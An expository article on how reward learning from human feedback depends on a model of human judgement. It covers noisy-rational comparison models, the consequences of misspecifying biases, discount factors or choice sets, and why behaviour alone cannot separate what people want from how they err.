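# Psychological models of human judgement for inferring what people want from their feedback

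## What must be assumed in order to read a person's wants from their feedback?

Reward inference is the estimation of what a person wants from what that person does or says. It matters in AI because engineers have to give a system a goal, and often they cannot write that goal down. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and error, the goal is expressed as a *reward function*, which gives outcomes or actions a numerical score, higher for better ones. The rules of a video game supply this score, but nothing comparable exists for a poem. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of deciding which of two short poems about an optimistic goldfish is better. This question has no reference answer to check against, unlike the question of who is president of the United States. So developers ask people and estimate the reward function from their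 replies.

An *evaluator*, the person who gives the feedback, may pick answer A because it is closer to what they want, because they were tired, or because it sounded confident. To infer what the evaluator wants from that choice, a learning algorithm needs a *model of judgement*, a rule that gives the probability of each possible piece of feedback given what the evaluator wants, believes and tends to get wrong. The usual rule is that people choose what they want, apart from random mistakes. A smaller line of research tries to replace this rule with more psychologically realistic ones.

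### Learning from behaviour and learning from comparisons

*Inverse reinforcement learning* takes behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning takes a reward function and searches for behaviour that scores well. Suppose a person shows a robot how to cross a room by walking around the rug and stopping at a goal. Because they could have walked over the rug or stopped somewhere else, their path is evidence against any reward function that rewards stepping on the rug or penalises reaching the goal.

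Developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually relies on people's comparisons of answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes three stages. The language model first learns to imitate answers people have written. Evaluators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred answer higher. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving far from its starting point. Comparisons became common because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one.

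Comparisons also give little evidence of why a person prefers one response to another. Liu and his co-authors take an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on language models, in which a user asks who the South African president is. One model replies "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that political positions can change, and advises checking a recent source. The user preferred the second response, but the record does not show whether this was for its accuracy, its length or its note of caution. The reward model still has to divide the credit among these features, and the final stage of training then pushes the language model towards the ones it credited.

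Automatic checks have taken over part of this work. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes rewards from verifiable outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests, as the dominant approach for reasoning models and agents. Developers still use human judgement elsewhere. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference selection among the tasks of the crowd workers who help improve the company's models, and ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* reports that data vendors hire experts to write grading rubrics or grade samples for products such as slide decks.

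### The noisy-rational model

The standard model of judgement for comparisons fits on one line. Write r(A) for the reward of answer A. Then

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \operatorname{logistic}\big(\beta\,(r(A) - r(B))\big), \qquad \operatorname{logistic}(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The *rationality parameter*, β, sets how reliably the evaluator chooses the better option. At β = 0 the evaluator chooses at random, and when β is large they choose the better option almost every time. At β = 1, they choose it 73% of the time if the reward gap is 1, 88% if the gap is 2 and 95% if the gap is 3. If the gap is zero, they choose each option 50% of the time. Mistakes occur mostly when the options are close in reward and have no other pattern. Researchers call this *noisy rationality*, or Boltzmann rationality, after the expression in physics for the probability of states with different energies.

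Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the formula in 1952, before its use in AI, for ranking things by paired comparison. The mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce derived a version for any number of options from the assumption that the odds between two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Statisticians call the formula the Bradley-Terry-Luce model. Liu and colleagues write it without β, which loses nothing when comparisons are the only data, because β and the scale of the reward enter only as a product. Comparisons also cannot determine the level of the reward, because adding ten to every score leaves every probability unchanged. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable.

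*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers one justification for applying the Boltzmann model to people. It assumes that a person's choices come, on average, within some margin ε of the best available reward, and it assumes nothing else about their errors. The distribution that adds the least further information (the one with maximum entropy) is then the Boltzmann distribution, and a wider margin means a lower β. This is a reasonable argument for what to assume when we have no idea how people go wrong, but psychologists have proposed quite a few ideas about that.

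*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfectly Boltzmann chooser would have to estimate the value of every option perfectly. Such a person's only errors would be random slips in reporting their judgement. Real evaluators may misjudge the answer itself, for instance by missing a false claim in a long reply. Developers also usually hold β fixed across evaluators and comparisons, and they treat each comparison as independent of the last, although Lambert notes that preferences can shift while someone labels many examples in a row.

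### Corrections, demonstrations and stop commands

Comparisons come with their options printed on the screen. Other feedback does not. When somebody grabs a robot's arm, what did they choose, and over what? The answer that Jeon and colleagues give is to treat every kind of feedback as a *reward-rational choice*: an approximately rational pick from a set of options, which the learner may have to supply for itself. If C is the set of options and ψ(c) is the robot behaviour that option c stands for, the probability of choosing c is

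$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(\psi(c'))}}$$

With two options, this reduces to the formula for comparisons. The set C and the translation ψ differ from one kind of feedback to another.

| Feedback | Options open to the person | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | The two behaviours on show | The behaviour itself |
| Demonstration | Every path the person could have shown | The path itself |
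| Correction | Every push the person could have given | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new position |
| Stop command | Press the button, or do nothing | The path so far and then standing still, or the path the robot was about to take |
| Spoken instruction | Every instruction the person might have given | An even mixture of the paths that fit the words |

The stop command shows how much the option set contributes to the inference. Suppose β = 1, stopping is worth 0, and the robot's planned path is worth −3 under one candidate reward function and +3 under another. The person would press stop with 95% probability under the first and 5% under the second, so a single press favours the first by about 20 to 1. Jeon and colleagues want the robot to make this inference so that, after someone switches it off in a panic, it also avoids the same disaster next time.

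The inference works only if the person had those options. If they had left the room, they didn't choose to stay silent, but a learner that assumes they were watching will still count their silence 20 to 1 in favour of approval. The paper acknowledges that nobody observes an implicit set of options, so the learner may get the set wrong and infer a worse reward. Leaving options out also causes errors. A robot that stands still when told "Do not go into the water" has obeyed the instruction but misread the speaker, since a person who wanted it to stand still would have said so.

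### One result, three readings

Suppose now that the options are clear and the data plentiful, and that evaluators comparing answers A and B to the same question choose A 73% of the time. Under the noisy-rational model with β = 1, A's reward exceeds B's by ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.0, which makes A the better answer by a comfortable margin.

But suppose A sounds confident, B does not, and evaluators add a bonus b to any answer that sounds confident. The probability of choosing A is then logistic(r(A) + b − r(B)), so the learner should subtract b from the gap of 1.0 to get r(A) − r(B).

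| Bonus for sounding confident | Inferred gap r(A) − r(B) | Share choosing A if neither sounded confident |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1.0 | 73% |
| 0.8 | +0.2 | 55% |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 38% |

In the middle row, A is barely better than B. In the bottom row, A is worse than B, and a system that learned from the uncorrected figure would produce more answers like A, which people want less. The data are the same in all three rows. These bonuses are invented, though experiments have found that real evaluators reward assertive answers.

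More data averages out random noise but not *systematic bias*, which is error in a predictable direction. With 100 independent comparisons, the standard error on the sum of the reward gap and the bonus is about 0.23, and with 10,000 it is about 0.02. The extra 9,900 comparisons give a more precise estimate of the sum, which is 1.0, but no information about how much of it is reward and how much is bonus.

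Adjusting β does not help either. Halving β doubles the inferred gap and doubling β halves it, but no positive β changes the gap's sign. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a fixed β treats every departure from the reward as uniform random noise, whereas cognitive biases are systematic and depend on context.

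They illustrate this with the Linda problem, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Participants read that Linda is 31, outspoken and very bright, that she studied philosophy and that as a student she cared about discrimination. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most pick the second, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A noisy-rational learner that took these picks as evidence of which answer is more accurate would favour the second, and its confidence would grow as more participants made the same mistake.

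### Describing judgement and correcting it

Probability theory gives the Linda problem an agreed right answer, "bank teller". It is a *normative* theory, meaning that it sets out how people ought to judge or choose. A *descriptive* model describes how people do judge, including their mistakes, so for the Linda problem it predicts the majority's error. *Prescriptive* work aims to help people judge better. It might involve rewording the question, giving people more time or, for the Linda problem, showing them a diagram with one circle inside another.

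Noisy rationality is normative at its core (choose the option with the highest reward), but engineers add noise and use it to describe how people behave. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, explain why engineers keep doing this. An engineer wants a theory that applies to new situations and also predicts well. Expected utility theory, on which a rational agent weighs the utility of each outcome by its probability, applies anywhere once the utilities are known, but people don't follow it. The biases that psychologists have catalogued since the 1970s describe people more accurately, but it is hard to tell in advance which bias will dominate in a new setting.

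Some descriptive models do have a general form. One is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed for risky choices. Ho and Griffiths show that it fits the same template as expected utility theory, in which the chance of choosing a gamble is proportional to exp(Σ pᵢ u(xᵢ)), where pᵢ is the probability of outcome xᵢ and u is its utility. Prospect theory replaces pᵢ with a weight π(pᵢ), which represents how people distort probabilities, and its u treats gains and losses differently. Both models treat choice as noisy, but prospect theory changes the underlying calculation to bring it closer to how people choose.

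Ho and Griffiths call a model that predicts choices from wants and beliefs a *forward model*, and one that infers wants and beliefs from choices an *inverse model*. Reward inference needs an inverse model, and a good forward model is only part of one. Every row of the table above predicts the 73% perfectly. To choose among the rows, someone has to establish whether the bonus exists and how large it is, then decide whether it is an error. An evaluator might like confident answers, in which case the bonus belongs in the reward.

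The example leaves three questions open. The first is how much the model of judgement matters in practice, since ignoring a bonus of 0.8 left the ranking intact but ignoring one of 1.5 reversed it. The second is what other data or assumptions, if any, could correct a false model, since more comparisons of the same kind cannot. The third is how to test whether a model correctly separates wants from errors in real people, whose wants can't be observed directly.

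## How wrong can the model of judgement be before the inferred reward misleads?

A model of judgement can be somewhat wrong and still be useful, just as ignoring a small bonus for confident answers did not change their ranking. *Misspecification* is the mismatch between the model the learner assumes and the process that produced the feedback. Most of the theory concerns inverse reinforcement learning, and the founding results date from 2017 to 2024.

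### Growing confidence in a false reward

In *Model Mis-specification and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Steinhardt and Evans describe Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task such as writing a paper. She loses 1 point for doing the work and gains R points for finishing the paper, and finishing sooner is very slightly better. She leaves it until the last possible day. A perfectly rational person would write the paper on the first day or never, so a learner that assumes Alice is noisily rational treats each idle day as evidence that R is less than 1. After six days, it is very confident that she does not care about the paper. A learner that allows for the possibility that Alice gives too much weight to the present never becomes confident of this.

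For illustration, suppose a learner expects a person who cares about the paper to idle on 30% of days and a person who doesn't care to idle on 70%. Each idle day then multiplies the odds that the person doesn't care by 0.7/0.3, so six idle days multiply them by about 161. Bayesian inference only compares the explanations it has been given. If procrastination is not among them, the learner will treat idle days caused by procrastination as evidence for whichever available explanation predicts them best.

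Accurate prediction doesn't guarantee that the inferred reward is right either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model that includes the goal could predict all 100, but a small error in how it represents the person's plan could make it wrong on more than one day, and then the model with the wrong explanation would fit better.

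Rohin Shah, who republished the essay in a series on learning human values, noted that some of the problems it raises are practical. For instance, the shortage of long-term records of individual people would not matter to a learner that had a person's entire *policy* (the probability of each action they might take in every situation). This leaves open how much error such a learner would still make.

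### When a false model does no harm

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer that question by giving the learner unlimited data, so that any error left over comes from the model. Let f be the model the learner assumes and g the process that really turns wants into behaviour. Each takes a reward function and returns a policy. If the true reward function is R\*, the learner sees the policy g(R\*) and settles on some reward function R_H for which f(R_H) = g(R\*). The model f is *robust* to g if this always leads somewhere acceptable:

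$$f(R_1) = g(R_2) \;\Rightarrow\; R_1 \equiv R_2 \qquad \text{for all reward functions } R_1, R_2$$

Skalse and Abate use the symbol ≡ to mean "equivalent", and they define a lenient and a strict version. Under the lenient version, two reward functions are equivalent if the same policies are best under both. The strict version requires both functions to rank all policies in the same order, which matters when the best policy turns out to be unavailable. The full definition also requires that f would succeed on data that fitted it perfectly, and that g never produces behaviour that is impossible under f.

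They then prove that f is robust to g exactly when g = f ∘ t for some t that maps every reward function to an equivalent one. So a person can depart from the model harmlessly only if they behave as the model would predict for someone with a different but equivalent reward function.

The evaluator who likes confident answers shows how demanding this definition is. Their choices are exactly what the noisy-rational model predicts for an unbiased evaluator whose reward function adds b points to every confident answer, so t is "add b to confident answers". With b = 0.8, this preserved the ranking of the two answers in the example, but it would reverse the ranking of any pair in which the confident answer was worse by less than 0.8. Because the definition covers every reward function, the model is not robust to any bonus, however small.

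For the noisy-rational model, Skalse and Abate's results come out as follows.

| What the learner has wrong | Best policies guaranteed? | Full ranking guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|
| The rationality parameter β | Yes | Yes |
| The exact probabilities, though the best action is still the likeliest | Yes | No |
| How heavily the person discounts the future | No | No |
| How the person thinks actions lead to outcomes | No | No |

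As an example of the second row, suppose a diner likes dish A best, then B, then C, but orders them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time because C is at the top of the menu. A noisy-rational learner correctly ranks A first but wrongly ranks C above B, an error that nobody will notice until A is unavailable.

A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour does worse because it tolerates no misspecification. The third standard model, maximum causal entropy, assumes that people trade off reward against keeping their behaviour random. A learner using this model still recovers the full ranking if it has the wrong weight on randomness, but not under any other error.

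A wrong value of β, the parameter for how rational the evaluator is, does no harm when data are unlimited and all of one kind, because it only rescales the inferred reward. With few data it can do harm, and *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful. Suppose an evaluator prefers A to B by 2 points but picks B by accident, and the learner is comparing the truth with the opposite hypothesis, that B is better by 2 points. The accidental choice favours the opposite hypothesis by e^{2β} to 1, which is about 2.7 to 1 if the learner uses the true β of 0.5 and about 400 to 1 if it uses 3. A wrong β also matters when a learner combines several kinds of feedback, because β determines how much weight each kind gets. In the same paper, a robot that had learned how unreliable a person's demonstrations were could ask for comparisons instead,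 and it inferred the person's reward function more accurately.

### Small errors about time and consequences

The two "no" rows at the bottom of the table are more surprising. The *discount factor*, γ, is the value of a reward one step from now relative to the same reward today, and researchers often set it fairly arbitrarily. Skalse and Abate explain the problem with a choice between a direct route and a detour. For example, the direct route might be worth 1 point, while the detour loses 90 points now and gains 100 at the next step. With γ = 0.90, the detour is worth −90 + 0.90 × 100 = 0, so the person prefers the direct route by 1 point. A second person with the same discount factor, who neither loses nor gains points on the detour, also prefers the direct route by 1 point, so the two people behave identically.

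A learner that assumes γ = 0.95 must treat the two reward functions differently. It values the first person's detour at −90 + 95 = 5 points, which beats the direct route, and the second person's at 0. The learner may therefore infer the second reward function when the first is true, which reverses the ranking. The error in the detour's value is 0.05 times the delayed payment, so if the detour cost 9,000 points and paid 10,000, the error would be 500.

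A nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct ranking of policies, as Skalse and Abate had presumed in 2023 that it would. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they replace the yes-or-no test of equivalence with a distance that runs from 0, when two reward functions rank all policies identically, to 1, when they rank them in opposite orders. Unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. Skalse and Abate prove that if the assumed discount factor is even slightly wrong, the inferred reward cannot be guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one. This holds for any model that discounts the future in the usual way, including all three standard ones.

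The same goes for mistakes about *dynamics*, the probabilities with which actions lead to outcomes. The paper's example is a grid with a slippery floor, where someone who steps right is equally likely to move straight right, diagonally up-right or diagonally down-right. One reward function gives +1 for each of these moves. Another gives −1 for the straight move and +2 for each diagonal. Leftward moves get the same scores with the signs reversed. Both functions average +1 for a step right, so they lead to the same behaviour on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where every step goes straight, the first favours going right and the second favours going left. If the person thinks the floor is slippery and the learner thinks it is dry, the learner cannot tell which reward function the person has in mind.

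These two theorems apply to demonstrations and to feedback about systems that act over many steps, but not to a comparison of two finished poems, which involves no discounting or dynamics.

The 2024 paper's third negative result does apply to simple comparisons. It shows that a tiny change in behaviour can reverse the inferred ranking. If an evaluator picks A over B 50.1% of the time, the noisy-rational model ranks A above B, but if they pick A 49.9% of the time, it ranks B above A. Skalse and Abate concede that this is not too worrying when it affects only people who barely care which answer they get. But they prove that requiring reward functions to be large does not remove the problem, because a reward function can be large in ways that don't affect the ranking. For example, it could give both answers ten points and A an extra thousandth of a point.

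These are all worst-case results, so a single pair of reward functions is enough to break a guarantee, even if the model works for most others. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and suggest that ruling out some reward functions in advance might restore some guarantees. For example, if only one transition in the environment carries any reward, the discount factor no longer affects which policy is best.

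### A limit on the damage

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more hopeful conclusion, although it also begins with a case where inference fails badly. A person picks a number between 0 and 1, and a hidden parameter θ determines whether low or high numbers earn more. The learner assumes the person is noisily rational, which is true except that when θ is almost 0, the person greatly overvalues a tiny range of numbers next to 1. Because the range is so small, the learner's model of the person is nearly perfect overall. But if the only recorded choice falls in that range, the learner infers that θ is close to 1, which is nearly the largest possible error.

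Hong and colleagues prove that someone can build such a case for any set of recorded choices when actions are continuous. They also argue that it is unlikely to arise by itself, since the quirk has to sit exactly where the data happen to be. To exclude it, they assume that the log-probability of each action, plotted against the parameters of the reward function, forms a curve with a single peak and at least some minimum curvature c. They also assume that the data single out one reward function. Then

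$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2\big] \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side contains the expected squared distance between the inferred parameters and the true ones. The right side contains the average divergence between the person's real choice probabilities, π\*, and the assumed ones, π̃, in the situations the person meets. Divergence is a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts choices that follow another, and it is zero if they match. If a better psychological model cuts the divergence to a quarter, the limit on the distance falls by half.

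The assumption about single peaks can fail even for a person with no bias. The intuition behind it is that if you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, raising the reward for chocolate will never make you switch to vanilla. However, Hong and colleagues give a small navigation problem in which going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between, so the curve for "up" has two peaks.

They also derive limits on the divergence for particular biases, such as a wrong discount factor, but the constants in these limits can be very large. One of their test environments has five actions, a top reward of 3 and a discount factor of 0.98. For a person who discounts at 0.97, the formula caps the divergence at about 500. That cap is too loose to be useful, because the divergence is at most 2.3 even between two people whose choice probabilities differ by up to a factor of ten.

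The experiments are therefore better evidence than the formula. In three small grids, a simulated person heads past lava towards a goal, with a safer but less valuable stopping point on the way. Hong and colleagues made this person either underestimate the chance of slipping or care too little about the future, then had a noisy-rational learner infer the goal's value. In all three grids, the error in the inferred value grew more slowly than the divergence. They found the same in Lunar Lander, a simple video game, where the learner inferred the landing pad's position from simulated players who misjudged the engine's power or were still learning the game.

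For their last experiment, Hong and colleagues recorded ten real players of Lunar Lander, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled recordings and used it as the "true" human policy. As they moved the learner's model step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation, the error in the inferred position fell. This is encouraging, but the experimenters were certain to reach the right model because they already had it, while a psychologist who improves a model by trial and error can't be sure of getting there.

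### Why both results can be true

Skalse and Abate criticise this work for its assumptions and for measuring error as the distance between parameters. By that measure, multiplying a reward function by a thousand produces a large error even though it changes no decisions, while two tiny reward functions count as close even if their rankings are opposite. The criticism is fair, but the theorems are still consistent with each other because they address different questions, as the detour shows.

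Suppose the learner knows that the detour costs 90 and that the person values the detour at 0, and needs to estimate only the payment. If it assumes γ = 0.95, it estimates the payment at 90/0.95 ≈ 94.7, when the true value is 100. If it assumes γ = 0.91, it estimates 98.9. A more accurate model gives a more accurate estimate, as Hong and colleagues predict. If the learner has to estimate the cost as well, then a cost of 90 with a payment of 100 fits the person's behaviour, but so do 9,000 with 10,000 and 0 with 0, and even a tiny error in γ can lead to arbitrarily large errors in the estimates. Skalse and Abate analyse this case.

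In each of Hong and colleagues' experiments, the learner estimates a single number within a fixed range. A reward model for text scores an almost unlimited variety of answers, so it looks more like the open-ended case, though its training also favours some reward functions over others. Skalse and Abate allow for this by noting that if the true reward function probably belongs to a restricted family, and the learner always picks from that family, a guarantee that holds within the family will probably hold in practice. But this requires finding a family that is small enough to help and still contains what people want.

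### Mistakes about what else the person could have chosen

A learner can also have the right rule for how people choose but be wrong about which options they considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, fuller packet in dull packaging. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

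They tested such mistakes with simulated people who demonstrated routes through grids containing lava. For each kind of mistake, they randomly drew 24 pairs of option sets: the set the person chose from and the set the robot assumed. They then compared how well the robot did with the wrong set and with the right one.

| Where the best option is | The robot's assumed set | Average loss from the mistake |
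|---|---|---|
| In both sets | Too small | 0.04 |
| In both sets | Too large | −0.04 |
| In both sets | Overlaps with the person's | −0.001 |
| Only in the robot's set | Too large | 0.228 |
| Only in the robot's set | Overlaps with the person's | 2.059 |

When the person had access to the best option, the mistakes caused almost no loss on average, and assuming too large a set of options even helped slightly. Freedman and colleagues prove more generally that the expected loss is exactly zero if the person would give the same feedback from either set and each mismatch is as likely as its reverse. Under these conditions, swapping the sets turns a harmful case into an equally helpful one. The losses cancel only across mistakes in both directions, so a designer whose robots always err in the same direction cannot rely on this result.

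The losses in the bottom row are much larger, nearly 25 in one case. Suppose a person can only choose between two terrible routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. If the robot's assumed set leaves out the other terrible route and includes several good ones, the person seems to have picked the worst route available, and the robot infers that they like lava.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming too many options, but an oversized set is safe only if people notice the best option in it. Their approach would make the disastrous case rarer, but it wouldn't have helped in the peanut example, where the robot's mistake was to assume too many. In another of their tests, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they had also considered a route that stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava altogether, and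 the loss was 0.666.

### Errors that reveal what people want

A person who sometimes makes mistakes can reveal more about what they want than one who never does, because how often they err shows how strongly they prefer one option to another. A perfectly rational person picks A over B every time, whether A is better by 1 point or by 3. A noisy-rational person picks B by mistake less often when A is better by 3 points than when it is better by 1.

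*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) shows that systematic biases can be informative too. In one example, a driver may or may not care about speed. A rational driver merges and stays in lane either way, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they care. A short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to pass on the right, because that gains more ground at that moment. Here is a version with invented numbers, in which the overtaking car later gets stuck.

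| | Overtaking: now | Overtaking: later | Total | Staying in lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver who likes speed | +3 | −6 | −3 | 0 |
| Driver who does not | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Rational drivers stay in lane whether or not they like speed, so a learner can't infer this preference by watching them. Drivers who look only at the immediate reward overtake if they like speed and don't otherwise, so a learner that knows they are short-sighted can identify their preference from a single manoeuvre.

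A noisy-rational learner infers the opposite from the same manoeuvre. With β = 1, it predicts that a driver who likes speed will overtake 5% of the time, since overtaking loses them 3 points overall, and that a driver who doesn't will overtake 27% of the time. If its prior is 50%, seeing a driver overtake once lowers its probability that the driver likes speed to 15%. After three such observations, the odds against the truth are about 180 to 1, so the learner would have been more accurate if it had ignored the driver.

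Chan and colleagues simulated people in 20 small random environments with eight different departures from perfect rationality, including noise, optimism, an illusion of control and several forms of short-sightedness. When the learner had the correct model of each departure and enough data, all but the one modelled on prospect theory revealed more about the reward function than perfect rationality did, at their most favourable strengths. Many other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse. When the learner instead treated biased people as noisy-rational, it could end up further from the truth than its initial guess.

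In simulations, a learner that knew the right type of bias but only roughly how strong it was still did better than one that assumed noisy rationality. However, the experimenters told the learner the type of bias. A learner that has to work it out from behaviour faces a harder problem, because the same behaviour can fit many combinations of wants and biases.

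## Why can behaviour alone not separate what people want from how they err?

A learner may have to infer both what a driver wants and how short-sighted the driver is from the driving alone. This raises the question of *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited data of a given kind would single out one reward function, up to differences that do not matter. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) show that behaviour cannot single out a reward function without some assumption about how people err. They also argue that a preference for simple explanations cannot replace that assumption.

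### Three sources of ambiguity

Some ambiguity is harmless, such as the scale and level of the scores, which do not affect how policies rank.

Other ambiguity arises because the learner has watched the person in too few environments. For instance, the two reward functions led to the same steps on the slippery floor, but the learner could tell them apart by also watching the person on a dry floor. Armstrong and Mindermann take this distinction from Amin and Singh (2016), and report that this second kind of ambiguity disappears once the learner has seen optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics.

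Observing a person in more environments resolves the ambiguity only if the person behaves optimally. If they may be irrational in some unknown way, the ambiguity can remain however many environments we observe. For example, an evaluator who picks confident answers on every topic may like confidence or may mistake it for accuracy, and her choices on a thousand more topics will fit both explanations.

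| What the learner does not know | Example | Does more watching help? |
|---|---|---|
| The scale and zero point of the scores | Every score is doubled | No, but the ranking is the same |
| What the person would do elsewhere | The learner has seen only a slippery floor | Yes |
| How the person errs | Confidence may be a want or a source of error | No |

### Any reward fits any behaviour

To isolate the problem in the bottom row, Armstrong and Mindermann give their learner the person's entire policy and the way actions lead to outcomes. This is all that observation could provide, and with it the learner can already predict the person's behaviour perfectly.

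They then represent the person as a pair (p, R). The reward function R scores each action in each situation between −1 and 1. The *planner* p maps a reward function to a policy, and it contains all of the person's reasoning, skill and bias. A pair is *compatible* with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. The learner has to choose the right pair from the compatible ones.

Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So whether we claim that the evaluator who picks confident answers wants accurate answers, vague answers or answers in Latin, some planner maps that want to her actual choices.

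The second half of the theorem is that if a planner can produce π, some reward function makes it do so. A perfect fit between a reward function and the behaviour therefore does not confirm that researchers who fixed the planner in advance chose the right one.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites this result as a difficulty with learning from demonstrations. The result also applies to comparisons, because choosing between two answers is an action too, and for any reward function there is a planner that would produce that choice.

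How badly could a system do if it acted without knowing R? Its *regret* is the shortfall of its policy from the best achievable under R. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from Everitt and colleagues (2017), who had studied learners that observe a corrupted reward:

$$\max_{R}\ \operatorname{Reg}(\pi, R)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}\ \max_{\pi',\,R}\ \operatorname{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

Whatever policy the system follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the largest possible regret. Let R be the reward function with the widest gap in reward between its best and worst policies. Under R, the system's regret is the difference in reward between the best policy and its own. Under the opposite reward function, −R, the worst policy becomes the best, so the system's regret is the difference between its own policy and that one. The two regrets add up to the whole gap, so at least one of them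 must be at least half of it.

Suppose a system has to choose between two answers, A and B, one worth +1 and the other −1, without knowing which is which. The largest possible regret is 2. If the system tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1 whichever answer is better. If it always gives answer A, its regret is 0 if A is better and 2 if B is.

These results are less surprising than they may sound, because they place no restrictions on the planner. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper in 2018, found little new in them, since Everitt and colleagues had already proved much the same. The reviewer considered the argument about simplicity the paper's main contribution.

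### Three absurd explanations

That argument starts with three pairs that fit any policy, which Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate. For the evaluator who always picks the more confident answer, they amount to the following.

| Planner | Reward function | What this implies about the evaluator | What a system maximising the reward would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns her policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing | Anything, since all actions score the same |
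| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does, and never errs | Copy her, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she would do, 0 for anything else | She hates every choice she makes | Anything she would not do |

Each pair predicts her choices perfectly. Scientists often face absurd theories that fit all the data, and they usually dismiss them using Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are preferable. One might expect it to work here too.

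### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. A learner can turn this into a prior, for example by halving an explanation's initial probability for every extra bit in its shortest program.

Now take any pair (p, R) that is compatible with the evaluator's policy, and the shortest program that writes it out. Adding a short instruction to apply p to R gives a program that writes out her policy. Another short instruction turns that policy into the indifferent planner, and one more supplies a reward of zero. If these instructions add at most c bits, then

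$$K(p_\pi, 0)\ \le\ K(p, R) + c \qquad \text{for every compatible pair } (p, R)$$

where K is the complexity and (p_π, 0) is the indifferent planner with zero reward. Equally short instructions produce the greedy and anti-greedy pairs. All three absurd pairs are therefore within c bits of the simplest explanation of her behaviour, whatever that is.

If a sensible pair of planner and reward function fits the behaviour, so does the pair with both parts negated. A planner p turns a reward function R into behaviour. Its negative, −p, reverses the sign of every reward before planning, so (−p)(R) = p(−R), and therefore (−p)(−R) = p(R). The negated pair is also almost as simple, because a couple of minus signs add very little to the program.

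For example, take the evaluator who values answer A 0.2 more than B and adds a bonus of 0.8 to A for sounding confident. She picks A with probability logistic(0.2 + 0.8), or 73%. In the negated pair, she values A 0.2 less than B, but her planner flips the difference to +0.2 before adding the bonus, so she again picks A 73% of the time. The negated pair implies that she prefers B but usually picks A. If the original pair were correct and a system inferred the negated one, it would try to give her the answers she least wants.

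Other measures of simplicity do not obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann show that the indifferent pair is still close to the simplest possible when the measure also counts a program's running time. So are the other two pairs, if planners can read the program that computes the reward. Penalising only complicated reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while penalising only complicated planners favours the greedy pair. Requiring the planner and reward to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs, but could still allow a hybrid that uses the indifferent pair in some situations and the greedy pair in the rest.

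### What is proved and what is conjectured

These results assume a "reasonable" programming language, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as one where c is intuitively small. They acknowledge that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes millions of symbols, and Occam's razor would then work perfectly.

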